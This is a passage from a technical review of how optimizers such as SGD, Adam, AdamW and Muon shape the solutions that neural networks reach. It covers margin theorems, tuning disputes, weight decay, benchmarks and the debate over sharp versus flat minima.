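Apart from momentum, each step in the table is roughly the *steepest* one under its measure, meaning that it lowers the loss fastest among all steps of the same size. This explains the margins. Suppose the loss on each example is e^(−z), where z is the example's lead, the amount by which the right answer is ahead. Let M be the largest margin that weights of size 1 can achieve. A step of size 1 in the best direction would raise every lead by at least M, which lowers the loss at a rate of at least M times its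 current value. The steepest step does at least as well. After steps with a total size of S, the loss is therefore at most about e^(−MS), so every example has a lead of at least about MS. The weights can't be larger than about S, so the smallest lead per unit of weight size is at least about M. By definition, it can't be more than M.

This sketch ignores the starting weights and the errors from finite steps, and a full proof has to control both. Soudry and colleagues gave a full proof for gradient descent. Adam is harder to analyse because its step is a ratio of two running averages and only resembles the sign of the gradient. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves that Adam without ε still reaches the largest max-norm margin. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proves the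 spectral-norm result for Muon with exact orthogonalisation.

### No bias is best for every target

Adam's bias hurts in Wilson and colleagues' example, but a different target reverses the ranking. Suppose the only training example has inputs 2 and 1 and a positive label. The table shows the weights that each bias selects, scaled so that the training example scores 1, which makes the training loss the same in every row. The first row is for coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step and favors weights with a small L1 norm (the sum of their absolute values).

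The last two columns give the test error on new inputs that are equally likely to point in any direction. The label is the sign of the input's first coordinate for the *sparse* target and the sign of the sum of its two coordinates for the *dense* target. The training example has a positive label under both targets.

| Bias | Weights | Error, sparse target | Error, dense target |
|---|---|---|---|
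| L1 norm (coordinate descent) | (0.50, 0) | 0% | 25% |
| Euclidean norm (gradient descent) | (0.40, 0.20) | 15% | 10% |
| Max-norm (Adam without ε) | (0.33, 0.33) | 25% | 0% |

Each extreme bias is perfect for one target and worst for the other, while gradient descent is second in both columns. Since the training data are identical for the two targets, a practitioner could not tell from them which optimizer to use.

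*HORST* (2026), a paper on optimizers for sparse transformers, illustrates the sparse case at a larger size, with 100 features, 80 training examples and a target that depends on only a few features. SGD put slightly more weight on the informative features but also put a good deal on the useless ones. A multiplicative version of SGD, which has an L1 bias, kept the useless weights close to zero. According to the paper, a max-norm bias should spread weight over all 100 features. All the optimizers ran for the same number of steps, so the comparison did not hold training loss exactly equal.

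Wilson and colleagues' problem is also sparse, since only one feature predicts the label on new data. Their example therefore supports the claim that optimizers reach different solutions more strongly than the claim that SGD's solution is generally better.

### Do the results extend to neural networks?

*Identity Crisis* directly demonstrates this in convolutional networks, the standard kind for images. The researchers trained networks to reproduce their input, using a single picture of a handwritten 7 as the only training example. A network can fit that picture by copying whatever it receives, by drawing a 7 every time, or in many other ways. The researchers compared SGD, AdaGrad, RMSProp, Adam and Adamax (a variant of Adam). They report that the optimizers reached different global minima of the training loss, and that the resulting networks gave drastically different outputs on new pictures.

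Some of the adaptive methods needed smaller learning rates to keep the weights from exploding, so the team also ran SGD at those rates for comparison. The evidence is a set of pictures, without test errors or a ranking, and the team did not search thoroughly for the best learning rates. Still, it shows that the effect isn't limited to linear models.

The margin theorems now reach some networks as well. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study homogeneous networks, in which scaling up all the weights only scales up the output, as in the ReLU networks described earlier. For such networks they prove that Adam tends towards a max-norm margin and Muon towards a spectral-norm margin, under these assumptions:

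- The network's output is a smooth function of its weights. This excludes ordinary ReLU networks but allows units that square the ReLU's output.
- Training uses the whole dataset at every step, and the steps are infinitely small, with a learning rate that decays fast enough.
- The direction of the weights converges, and the margin stays above zero in the limit.
- Adam has no ε, and Muon orthogonalises exactly.

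The conclusion is also weaker than in the linear case. The weights converge to a direction that satisfies the *KKT conditions*, the usual first-order conditions for an optimum under constraints, for the largest margin. In a network, many directions can satisfy these conditions without having the largest margin overall, so the starting weights can still matter, as they did in Liao and colleagues' experiments.

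To test the theory, Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to tell even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images. They trained until the loss fell to 10⁻⁸ and compared margins at equal loss. Gradient descent with normalised steps gave the largest Euclidean margin. Adam and Signum, which steps by the sign of the momentum, gave the largest max-norm margins, and Muon gave the largest spectral margin. The pattern also held for ReLU networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. These margins were measured on the training data, and Gronich and Vardi leave open the question of when an informed choice of optimizer could improve generalisation.

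They also cover the common practice of training some weights with Muon and the rest with Adam. The combined method tends towards a margin that mixes the two norms, and the ratio of the two learning rates sets the mixture, so changing only one learning rate changes the implicit bias. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar and colleagues, 2018) had already made the general point that changing a single setting can change an optimizer's bias. A description of Adam's implicit bias therefore needs to include the settings used.

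### What small batches change

Most of these theorems assume that every step uses the full training set, but practitioners train on small batches. This difference matters little for plain SGD. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) reports that earlier work showed SGD still approaches the largest Euclidean margin if the learning rate is small enough.

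Methods that fix the size of each step are more fragile. Li and colleagues give an example with two training points, (1, −½) in class 1 and (½, −1) in class 2. A linear classifier can separate them, but training that uses one point at a time and steps by the sign of the gradient fails to do so, whatever the learning rates and the order of the examples. The first point always moves the difference between the two classes' weights along (1, −1), and the second always moves it along (−1, 1). Both moves lie on the same line, and no point on that line classifies both examples correctly. Taking the sign discards the fact that the first coordinate is larger in magnitude in one example and the second is larger in the other.

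Momentum helps because it averages over batches before taking the sign. For linear classifiers with several classes, Li and colleagues prove that training with momentum reaches a margin of at least

M − 2(1 − β₁)B(B² − 1)R

provided this is positive. Here M is the largest possible margin, β₁ is the momentum setting, B is the number of batches per epoch, and R bounds the size of the inputs. The guarantee is very cautious. M can't exceed 2R, so with only ten batches per epoch the expression is positive only if β₁ is above roughly 0.999. Adam's usual value is 0.9. In their own experiment with ten batches per epoch, 0.99 was enough to bring a normalised version of SGD to the largest Euclidean margin, and 0.5 got part of the way. A correction that removes most of the batch noise, known as variance reduction, restores the full-batch margin for any batch size, though the guaranteed speed is lower.

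With one example per step and no momentum, the bias can change completely. Li and colleagues show that, on a specially built dataset, the limit depends on the number of examples in each class, not on which examples are hardest to separate. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, fed one example at a time, converges to the largest *Euclidean* margin, the same solution as gradient descent. In the same paper's analysis, Signum keeps its max-norm margin at any batch size, but Li and colleagues note that this analysis assumes the batches repeat in a fixed cycle.

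These results weaken any simple claim that Adam has one bias and SGD another, but not the claim that the update rule affects the solution, since batch size and momentum are part of that rule.

### Does ε undo the argument?

Critics can object that Wilson and colleagues left ε out of their analysis. Real implementations include it, and a large ε makes Adam behave like SGD with momentum.

In the four-example problem, the default ε of 10⁻⁸ makes almost no difference. The first gradients have sizes between 1 and 4. By the time they shrink to the size of ε, the errors are tiny and, if the learning rate is low enough for training to settle, the weights are very close to their final values. A large ε does change the result. With ε = 1, Adam's first step moves the label weight by 0.8η and each private weight by 0.5η, where η is the learning rate. As ε increases further, the solution approaches that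 of gradient descent, so tuning ε also changes the implicit bias.

The objection is stronger for classification, because the weights never stop moving. The gradients keep shrinking and eventually become much smaller than any fixed ε, so Adam with ε above zero ends up approaching the largest Euclidean margin, as gradient descent does.

Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculate how long Adam takes to move from the max-norm solution towards the Euclidean one. They analyse full-batch Adam with a small fixed ε and a learning rate that falls as a power of the step number. When the rate falls as 1/√t, Adam's updates start to resemble gradient steps after a time proportional to the square of log(1/ε), measured in steps. At that point the classifier still has nearly the largest max-norm margin. Getting appreciably closer to the Euclidean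 solution takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε. Reducing ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ therefore makes the first time about four times as long, and squares the second if the power stays the same.

The delay comes from the size of the weights. By the time Adam's steps become gradient-like, the weights have grown to a size proportional to log(1/ε). Adam has to move them a comparable distance to change their direction, but with gradient-like steps the distance travelled grows only as the logarithm of the summed learning rates.

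Fan and Szepesvári checked this on eight artificial datasets, each with 64 examples and 128 features. With ε at 10⁻¹¹, when Adam's steps came within about 6% of pure gradient steps, 83% of the original gap to the largest Euclidean margin still remained. The theory without ε therefore describes Adam for a long stretch of training, and few runs would reach the limit that the theory with ε describes. The proofs don't cover small batches, constant learning rates or neural networks.

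Muon has a similar constant, ε, and divides the gradient by its size plus ε. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that Muon as people run it, with a fixed number of Newton–Schulz rounds and ε above zero, ends at the same margin as gradient descent in linear classification. (The Frobenius norm is the Euclidean norm of a matrix.) A gradient far smaller than ε stays tiny after the division. Each Newton–Schulz round multiplies a tiny strength by about 3.44, so five rounds multiply it by about 485. The factor is the same for every direction, so the strengths keep their original proportions and the update is a scaled gradient.

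With the default ε of 10⁻⁷, this happens only when the gradient is well below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Before that, the five rounds bring the strengths closer together but don't make them equal. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a single training example, a 2 × 2 matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal. Gradient descent makes the first diagonal weight twice the second, and exact orthogonalisation makes them equal. Five standard rounds without ε make the first weight smaller, between 5/9 and 3/4 of the second, so this version of Muon maximises neither margin. They also show that a simpler Newton–Schulz formula recovers the spectral margin if the number of rounds grows slowly during training.

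### Does the bias appear too late to matter?

Another objection is that margin theorems describe what happens after infinitely many steps. This is a serious problem for gradient descent. Fan and Szepesvári cite a rate of 1/log t for the gap between its margin and the largest possible margin. At that rate, it takes 100 million steps to reach half the gap left after 10,000. A practical run will usually stop well short of the largest-margin solution, so its test error will depend on the path it takes as well as the solution it is approaching.

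The problem is smaller for Adam. Zhang, Zou and Cao prove that Adam without ε approaches its largest margin in polynomial time when the learning rate falls more slowly than 1/t, and Fan and Szepesvári's results show that a small ε doesn't prevent this. The problem doesn't arise for least squares, where the solutions are finite and gradient descent can reach its solution in a reasonable number of steps. In these settings, the optimizers' solutions differ well before the distant limit.

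Fan and Szepesvári note that Adam drifts slowly from the max-norm solution to the Euclidean one after training error has reached zero, and that this drift can improve or worsen predictions depending on the data. They connect the improvement to *grokking*, in which a network starts to perform well on new data long after it has fitted its training set. Stopping at a different time would then select a different solution, even with the same optimizer and zero training error.

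The timing is less clear for neural networks. In Gronich and Vardi's experiments, the direction of the weights hardly changed during the second half of training, but those runs continued to a loss of 10⁻⁸. Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a loss of 0.01. A language model that never fits its training text doesn't meet the theorems' conditions.

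## The view that the gap comes from tuning

The best-known practical evidence against adaptive methods is an image experiment by Wilson and colleagues. They trained a convolutional network with dropout on CIFAR-10, using two non-adaptive and three adaptive optimizers. SGD reached a test error of 7.65%, while RMSProp, the best of the adaptive methods, reached 9.60%. Each figure is an average over five random starts, with a spread of less than 0.2 points, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

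For each optimizer, Wilson and colleagues tried five logarithmically spaced initial learning rates and extended the grid whenever the best value lay at its edge. They also searched over schedules for lowering the learning rate. They left everything else, including ε, at the software's default. Because CIFAR-10 has no official validation set, they chose the settings with the lowest training loss after a fixed number of epochs.

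The adaptive methods led early in training. From about epoch 50, SGD and momentum had lower test error, although the adaptive methods still had lower training error. By epoch 100, SGD and momentum had lower training and test error.

Midway through this run, the methods that fitted the training images better did worse on new ones, which supports the idea that the optimizers generalise differently. But this compares networks at equal epochs, before training had finished. The final figures are weaker evidence because SGD had also fitted the training data better by then, which alone could explain its lower test error. Wilson and colleagues write that SGD did better on test data even where adaptive methods reached the same or lower training loss, but their end-of-training examples of this come from LSTMs, not CIFAR-10.

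### When one optimizer contains another

Choi and colleagues replied that Wilson's team had tuned too few of Adam's settings. In their argument, optimizer B *includes* optimizer A if, for any settings of A, some sequence of settings of B brings B's next step as close as we like to A's, whatever the weights and gradients so far. Momentum includes SGD exactly, because it reduces to SGD when γ = 0. Adam includes momentum only in the limit of very large ε.

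To see this, take Adam's update with β₁ = γ and β₂ = 0. The average of squared gradients is then just the latest squared gradient, so with α as Adam's learning rate, the step is

α m̂ₜ / (|gₜ| + ε)

Writing out the running average in m̂ₜ gives

m̂ₜ = (1 − γ)(gₜ + γgₜ₋₁ + γ²gₜ₋₂ + …) / (1 − γᵗ)

Now choose α = ηε(1 − γᵗ)/(1 − γ). The constants cancel, and Adam's step becomes

η(gₜ + γgₜ₋₁ + γ²gₜ₋₂ + …) / (1 + |gₜ|/ε)

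As ε grows, the denominator approaches 1 for every weight. The update then approaches η times the sum of past gradients, each discounted by γ per step, which is exactly the step that momentum takes with learning rate η. Setting β₂ to 0 simplifies the algebra but doesn't change the limit, because the root of the averaged squared gradients also stays finite for other values of β₂ as ε grows.

Choi and colleagues searched over ε and the ratio α/ε, rather than over ε and α separately, because the learning rate α has to grow along with ε.

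It follows logically that perfectly tuned Adam can't do worse than perfectly tuned momentum on any measure. But experiments are needed to show whether a search of realistic size finds the right settings, since they might be so extreme that nobody would try them.

Choi and colleagues tested this with six optimizers (SGD, momentum, Nesterov momentum, RMSProp, Adam and NAdam) on four main tasks. Nesterov momentum is a variant of momentum that computes the gradient one step ahead, and NAdam is Adam with Nesterov momentum.

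| Network | Data | Length of each run | Trials per optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 10,000 steps | 100 |
| ResNet-32 | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 steps | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 150,000 steps | 50 |
| Transformer | LM1B (English sentences) | 750,000 steps | 50 |

On all four tasks, no optimizer did worse, within the error bars, than one it includes as a special case, whether measured by validation error, test error or the number of steps needed to reach a target. The six optimizers were nearly indistinguishable on CIFAR-10, but on the transformer Adam reached SGD's final result in a quarter as many steps as SGD.

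### How the CIFAR-10 gap disappeared

Choi and colleagues then reran Wilson's experiment with the released code and the original grid of learning rates, and reproduced the original result, in which RMSProp and Adam had worse test error. Next they ran a random search that also covered momentum's γ and the ε of both adaptive methods. The search needed only 24 trials per optimizer to find a promising region and 16 more within it. With this tuning, all four optimizers they compared reached nearly the same test error.

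For Adam, the promising region had ε between 10⁶ and 10¹⁰. As derived above, Adam with ε this large is essentially momentum. This tie therefore provides almost no evidence about adaptive scaling, because the tuned ε had effectively removed it.

Another rerun by Choi and colleagues is stronger evidence for this view. Using their own code, they tuned only the learning rate and its schedule, and kept Wilson's values for every other setting, including the default ε. All the optimizers reached the same test error within the error bars, even though Adam still scaled each weight's step by its past gradients. The original protocol halved the learning rate every 25 epochs, whereas Choi and colleagues lowered it linearly and searched over how long and how far it should fall.

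Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, independently repeated the exercise. With Adam's defaults and a grid of learning rates, SGD performed best. When the grid also covered ε, all the optimizers performed about equally. They point out that a significance test doesn't guard against this, because it measures the noise between runs, not the effect of the researcher's choice of grid. They propose a form of random search that, for a fixed amount of computation, can't support both conclusions, though it doesn't guarantee that the conclusion it does support is true.

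The largest image result in Choi and colleagues' paper needs similar caution, because it is good evidence for thorough tuning but poor evidence for adaptive methods. ResNet-50 reached 77.1% validation accuracy on ImageNet with NAdam, compared with 76.5% for the best published result with standard image processing, which used momentum. But the winning ε was 9,475, so a gradient of 1 on a single weight would change the denominator by only about 0.01%. Unless gradients were enormous, this was very nearly plain Nesterov momentum. The search also selected label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in each label, for NAdam but not for Nesterov momentum.

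For the transformer, by contrast, the final search range for Adam's ε was 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, and Adam clearly outperformed momentum. Across the four main tasks, the best values of ε spanned ten orders of magnitude.

### What a tie after tuning proves

Choi and colleagues used validation error to choose settings within a family of update rules that includes momentum. Even if adaptive scaling always made generalisation worse, their procedure would still produce a tie, because the search would raise ε until the scaling vanished. In Wilson's artificial problem, for example, a large enough ε removes Adam's mistakes, but adaptive scaling still causes the failure at the default ε.

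The tie is therefore compatible with the view that each optimizer has its own implicit bias, but it contradicts the stronger belief that choosing Adam necessarily leads to a higher test error on images.

The experiment also did not compare networks at equal training loss. Choi and colleagues selected each optimizer's best trial by its performance on the validation set, so the best trials could have stopped at different training losses. They repeated the comparison with trials selected for lowest training loss, and the inclusion order held there too, but that result concerns how well each optimizer fits the data. Testing whether equal training loss gives equal test error requires holding the loss fixed across networks, as Jiang and colleagues did for their small networks.

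In the reproduction of Wilson's experiment, Adam and RMSProp did worse when only their learning rates were tuned and their other settings were left at the defaults. Choi and colleagues recommend tuning every setting of an adaptive method if the budget allows tens of runs or more. In many of their own searches, fewer than 20 trials were enough to get close to the best validation error, but preliminary runs had already narrowed the ranges, and someone starting without those ranges would need more trials. They also kept the batch size fixed for each task and warn that their detailed findings may not carry over to other tuning protocols.

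### Weight decay inside Adam

The CIFAR-10 comparison had another problem, unrelated to the number of trials. To limit overfitting, Wilson's protocol used an *L2 penalty*, which adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, with the same λ of 0.0005 for every optimizer, but the penalty has different effects in SGD and Adam.

The gradient of the penalty is λθ. In SGD, the update becomes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(gₜ + λθₜ) = (1 − ηλ)θₜ − ηgₜ

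Every weight shrinks by the same fraction ηλ at each step, which is weight decay. Programmers therefore long treated the L2 penalty and weight decay as the same thing, and many software libraries offered the penalty under the name "weight decay".

In Adam, the penalty's gradient joins the loss gradient before the division by √v̂ₜ + ε. The pull towards zero on a weight is then roughly

ηλθₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

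Under Adam, the penalty on weight size has less effect on weights with larger typical gradients. If two weights are the same size but have typical gradients of 1 and 0.01, the penalty pulls the first towards zero a hundred times more weakly than the second.

*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) proved that when an optimizer scales the gradient differently for different weights, no single L2 coefficient λ reproduces true weight decay. The paper introduced AdamW, which applies the decay separately from the gradient, so that every weight shrinks by the same fraction.

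"Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization" tested AdamW on CIFAR-10 with a 26-layer residual network. Adam's best results with an L2 penalty were about the same as with no penalty, and clearly worse than SGD's. AdamW's best results rivalled SGD's. In longer runs of 1,800 epochs with a larger network, AdamW's test error was about 15% lower than Adam's in relative terms (for example, 3.4% instead of 4%). Some of the gap remained, since SGD with decoupled decay and restarts was still slightly ahead on CIFAR-10.

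Loshchilov and Hutter also plotted test error against training loss for the best settings of each method. AdamW had lower test error at similar training loss, so its advantage did not come only from reducing the training loss further, though in the long runs it often did that too. They found the same pattern on a version of ImageNet with images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

This difference in generalisation occurs at roughly equal training loss, and it comes from explicit regularisation of the weights, not from implicit bias. In any older comparison that used the same L2 penalty for SGD and Adam, some of the gap attributed to adaptive gradients may have come from this effect.

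Adaptive scaling makes the L2 penalty act unevenly across weights, which also complicates the reruns with a tuned ε. When ε is very large, the divisor is the same for every weight, so the penalty acts evenly again. Raising ε above 10⁶ therefore removed both adaptive scaling and the uneven penalty, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. The run that tuned only the learning-rate schedule made neither change, which suggests that neither was strictly necessary for that network.

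It is less clear why decaying all weights at the same rate works better. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) offers an explanation based on the direction of the weights. During training, gradient steps grow a layer's weights and decay shrinks them until the two effects balance, after which the weights mostly rotate. Different parts of the network rotate at similar rates with AdamW, but with an L2 penalty in Adam the rate depends on the size of the gradients, so some parts rotate much faster than others. Researchers are still adjusting the decay rule. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reports steadier weights and better models with Scion, a relative of Muon, when λ falls in proportion to the learning rate.

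### The same dispute over language models

Optimizer research has since moved to language models, where new methods have to beat AdamW. They are usually judged by how much less data or time they need to reach a given validation loss. Wen and colleagues found that training and evaluation losses followed roughly the same trend for every optimizer they tested, so these benchmarks are more relevant to whether comparisons are fair than to the generalisation gap. The arguments about fairness closely resemble those about CIFAR-10.

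Many papers claimed that a new optimizer was up to twice as fast as AdamW. Several of them took AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. Wen and colleagues found that, for a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore be up to twice as fast as AdamW with the GPT-3 settings, yet no faster than a well-tuned AdamW.

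Their own tuning was much more thorough. For each of eleven optimizers, they varied one setting at a time over a grid, kept a change if it lowered validation loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change met that threshold. They did this in full for six combinations of model size and amount of data. For larger models, they retuned only the settings whose best values shifted with scale, and for the largest, with 1.2 billion weights, they extrapolated those values from the smaller models. No method was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest were matrix-based methods such as Muon and SOAP, which runs Adam in a rotated set of coordinates. At 1.2 billion weights, these methods were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW.

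*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) reports a different ranking, based on about 2,900 trained models with up to 720 million weights. At the largest size, AdEMAMix and MARS performed best, ahead of Muon. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower momentum average to Adam, and MARS reduces the noise in the gradients.

Wen's and Semenov's teams both tuned carefully by ordinary standards but disagreed about which optimizer was best. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov's team did its most extensive tuning with batches of about 20,000 or 130,000 tokens, where noise is a serious problem and methods that average it away have an advantage. Wen's team used batches of at least 400,000 tokens. Semenov's largest runs used batches closer to that size, but with lower learning rates. Wen's team also tuned separate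 learning rates for the two optimizers inside Muon.

Semenov and colleagues also found a reversal like the one on CIFAR-10. Earlier work had found SOAP better than AdamW, using settings common in a popular codebase: weak weight decay, a learning rate that fell only to a tenth of its peak, and an extra term in the loss. Semenov and colleagues trained a model with 583 million weights on 13 billion tokens. When they raised the weight decay to 0.1, let the learning rate fall to a hundredth of its peak and dropped the extra term, AdamW did better than SOAP.

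Weight decay mattered elsewhere too. The original Muon applied no weight decay to the matrices it trains, and a version that added it performed far better at all three model sizes tested. Lion and Signum with a decay of 0.5 beat AdamW with the usual 0.1 in all but the longest runs. AdamW also improved at 0.5 in those shorter runs, so raising the decay for only one side would have made a gain from the decay look like a gain from the optimizer.

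Tuning may partly explain why the advantage of matrix-based methods shrinks as models grow. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives rules for how each optimizer's learning rate should change with the network's width and depth, and sets weight decay inversely proportional to width. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and a third matrix method, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. With incorrect scaling, the advantage vanished quickly as the models grew.

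Small tuning errors can have this effect because language-model loss falls so slowly as computation increases. Qiu and colleagues cite an estimate that loss is proportional to computation to the power −0.05, in which case a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40% in the computation needed to reach it. Wen and colleagues checked their extrapolated settings with a full search at 1.2 billion weights, but only for AdamW, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. If their extrapolation was less accurate for Muon, Muon's true advantage at that size was larger than they measured. The two results remain unreconciled, and neither covers models near the size of current commercial ones.

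### Are default settings safe?

Someone who can do only one training run needs to know how well an optimizer works without tuning for the task. The AlgoPerf benchmark measures this. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the benchmark's latest round, in which each of 13 submissions had to use one configuration on nine tasks, including image classification, speech recognition, translation and language modelling. Only the batch size could change. The score depended on how long a submission took to reach a target validation result. Schedule-Free AdamW, which replaces the usual learning-rate schedule with an average of past weights, won but reached the target on only six of the nine tasks.

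To measure how much sharing settings hurts performance, Kasimbeg and colleagues also drew 100 random configurations for each of four optimizers. They scored each run by dividing the time allowed by the time needed, so a higher score means a faster run, and averaged the scores over the nine tasks. NAdamW is AdamW with Nesterov momentum, and DiLoCo wraps a second, slower momentum loop around AdamW.

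| Optimizer | Best settings for each task | Best single setting for all tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 | 47% |
| NAdamW | 1.51 | 0.99 | 66% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.40 | 0.58 | 42% |
| DiLoCo | 1.28 | 0.79 | 61% |

Muon was clearly the fastest when each task had its own settings, but NAdamW was slightly ahead when all the tasks had to share the same settings. Which optimizer is better therefore depends on the tuning budget, as it did on CIFAR-10. The search tried 100 configurations of each method, but Muon had five settings to tune and NAdamW had three, so Muon's result may also reflect a less thorough search. Choosing a configuration at random worked poorly for both, since about 70% of them scored 0.2 or less on average. For NAdamW, the best learning rates for two speech-recognition networks trained on the same recordings hardly overlapped.

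The second-placed submission was called AdEMAMix. Its slow momentum average was set to phase in over 500,000 steps, but no task ran for much more than 110,000, so the average had little effect and the submission behaved like a well-tuned AdamW. A version in which the slow average did take effect came twelfth.

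## The view that gradient noise or the loss surface decides

In small networks that Jiang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, batch size and learning rate predicted the generalisation gap at equal training loss, but the choice between momentum, Adam and RMSProp did not. One explanation is that the noise in small-batch gradients steers training towards flat regions of the loss surface, where networks generalise better. A related view is that most of the weight settings that give a suitable network low loss also generalise well, so the method used to find them matters less.

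### Why flat regions might generalise better

The training loss and the test loss form similar surfaces over all possible weights, but their low points lie in slightly different places. Suppose a network has a single weight w and a training loss of ½aw², and the test loss is the same curve shifted sideways by 0.1. Training ends at w = 0 with zero training loss. The test loss there is ½a(0.1)², which is 0.005 if the curvature a is 1 and 0.5 if a is 100.

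The variance of a batch gradient is inversely proportional to the batch size. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) suggests that the noise of small batches pushes the weights out of narrow valleys but is too weak to push them out of wide ones. With large batches, training tends to stay in the valley where it starts.

A high learning rate also prevents gradient descent from settling in sharp valleys, even without noise. On the curve above, each gradient step multiplies w by 1 − ηa, so w grows in magnitude at every step if ηa is above 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can't settle where the curvature is above 20.

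### Large batches and sharp minima

Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training data. They ran each combination from five random starts and continued until the loss stopped improving. To measure sharpness, they searched near the final weights θ for the highest training loss, letting each weight move by at most ε(|θᵢ| + 1):

sharpness = 100 × (highest nearby loss − L(θ)) / (1 + L(θ))

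The table gives their averages, with ε = 0.001 for sharpness. TIMIT is a collection of speech recordings.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, batch of 256 | Test accuracy, 10% batch | Sharpness, batch of 256 | Sharpness, 10% batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
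| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

A sharpness of 422 means that tiny changes to the weights can raise the loss by at least 4.2. Guessing evenly among 100 classes gives a loss of 4.6, so these changes undo most of what the network has learned. But the loss rose steeply in only about 5% of directions and was fairly flat in the rest.

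Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case. On CIFAR-100, the deep network fitted the training images slightly better with large batches than with small ones (99.6% against 99.1%) but scored 5 points lower on test images. Test accuracy didn't peak and then fall during training, so stopping earlier would not have closed the gap.

These results show that sharpness and test error rise together, but they don't establish that one causes the other. Keskar and colleagues also tried data augmentation and two other remedies on the large-batch runs. These narrowed the gap in test accuracy, but the minima remained relatively sharp.

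Batch size also changes the number of steps. On CIFAR-10, one epoch takes about 195 steps with batches of 256 and only 10 with batches of 5,000. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes experiments in which adjusting the number of steps removed the gap completely. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) made the same argument, and also notes that the weights move further from their starting point with small batches. The survey adds that a higher learning rate, raised gradually at the start, allowed batches of up to 8,192 images on ImageNet without loss of accuracy. Other teams still found a gap after searching for the best learning rate, so adjusting the learning rate doesn't always remove it.

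### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, object that the usual measures of sharpness depend on how the network is parameterized. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α changes the sharpness but leaves every output unchanged.

The smallest possible example has two positive weights, a and b, and outputs b × ReLU(ax). Suppose the only training example has input 1 and target 1, so the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every pair with ab = 1 has zero loss and gives the same output for every input. At such a pair, the second derivatives of the loss form the matrix

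| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | b² | 1 |
| **b** | 1 | a² |

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is a² + b², the curvature in the steepest direction. At (1, 1) it is 2, and at (10, 0.1) it is about 100. Dinh and colleagues prove that the same rescaling can make a minimum of any ReLU network with one hidden layer arbitrarily sharp, provided the loss has some curvature there.

Measuring flatness by the size of the low-loss region has the same problem. In the example, weights with nearly zero loss satisfy 1 − δ < ab < 1 + δ for some small δ. For each positive value of a, this band is 2δ/a wide, and adding up these widths over all positive a gives an infinite area, so every minimum is equally flat by this measure.

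The rescaling objection proves that a sharp network can generalise exactly as well as a flat one. Rescaling can't explain why Keskar and colleagues' large-batch networks had lower test accuracy, because it leaves test accuracy unchanged. But it does make their sharpness figures harder to interpret. For weights much smaller than 1, their search range is close to ε whatever the weight's size, so rescaling two layers can change the measured sharpness.

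A common remedy is *adaptive sharpness*, which limits each weight's change to a fraction of its own size. If a and b can each change by up to 10%, the loss in the example rises to at most ½(1.1² − 1)² ≈ 0.022 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

### Tests across many networks

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error in larger networks. They distinguished a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and test error are highly correlated, from a weak one, that the flattest networks generalise well even if some sharp ones do too.

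One of their tests used 56 vision transformers of the same architecture, trained on ImageNet with different amounts of dropout, weight decay and data augmentation. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. They also tested image and language transformers that other researchers had pretrained and then fine-tuned on a new task. Sharpness mostly correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, which helped generalisation in some experiments and hurt it in others. In several cases, the sharper networks did better on data from a different source.

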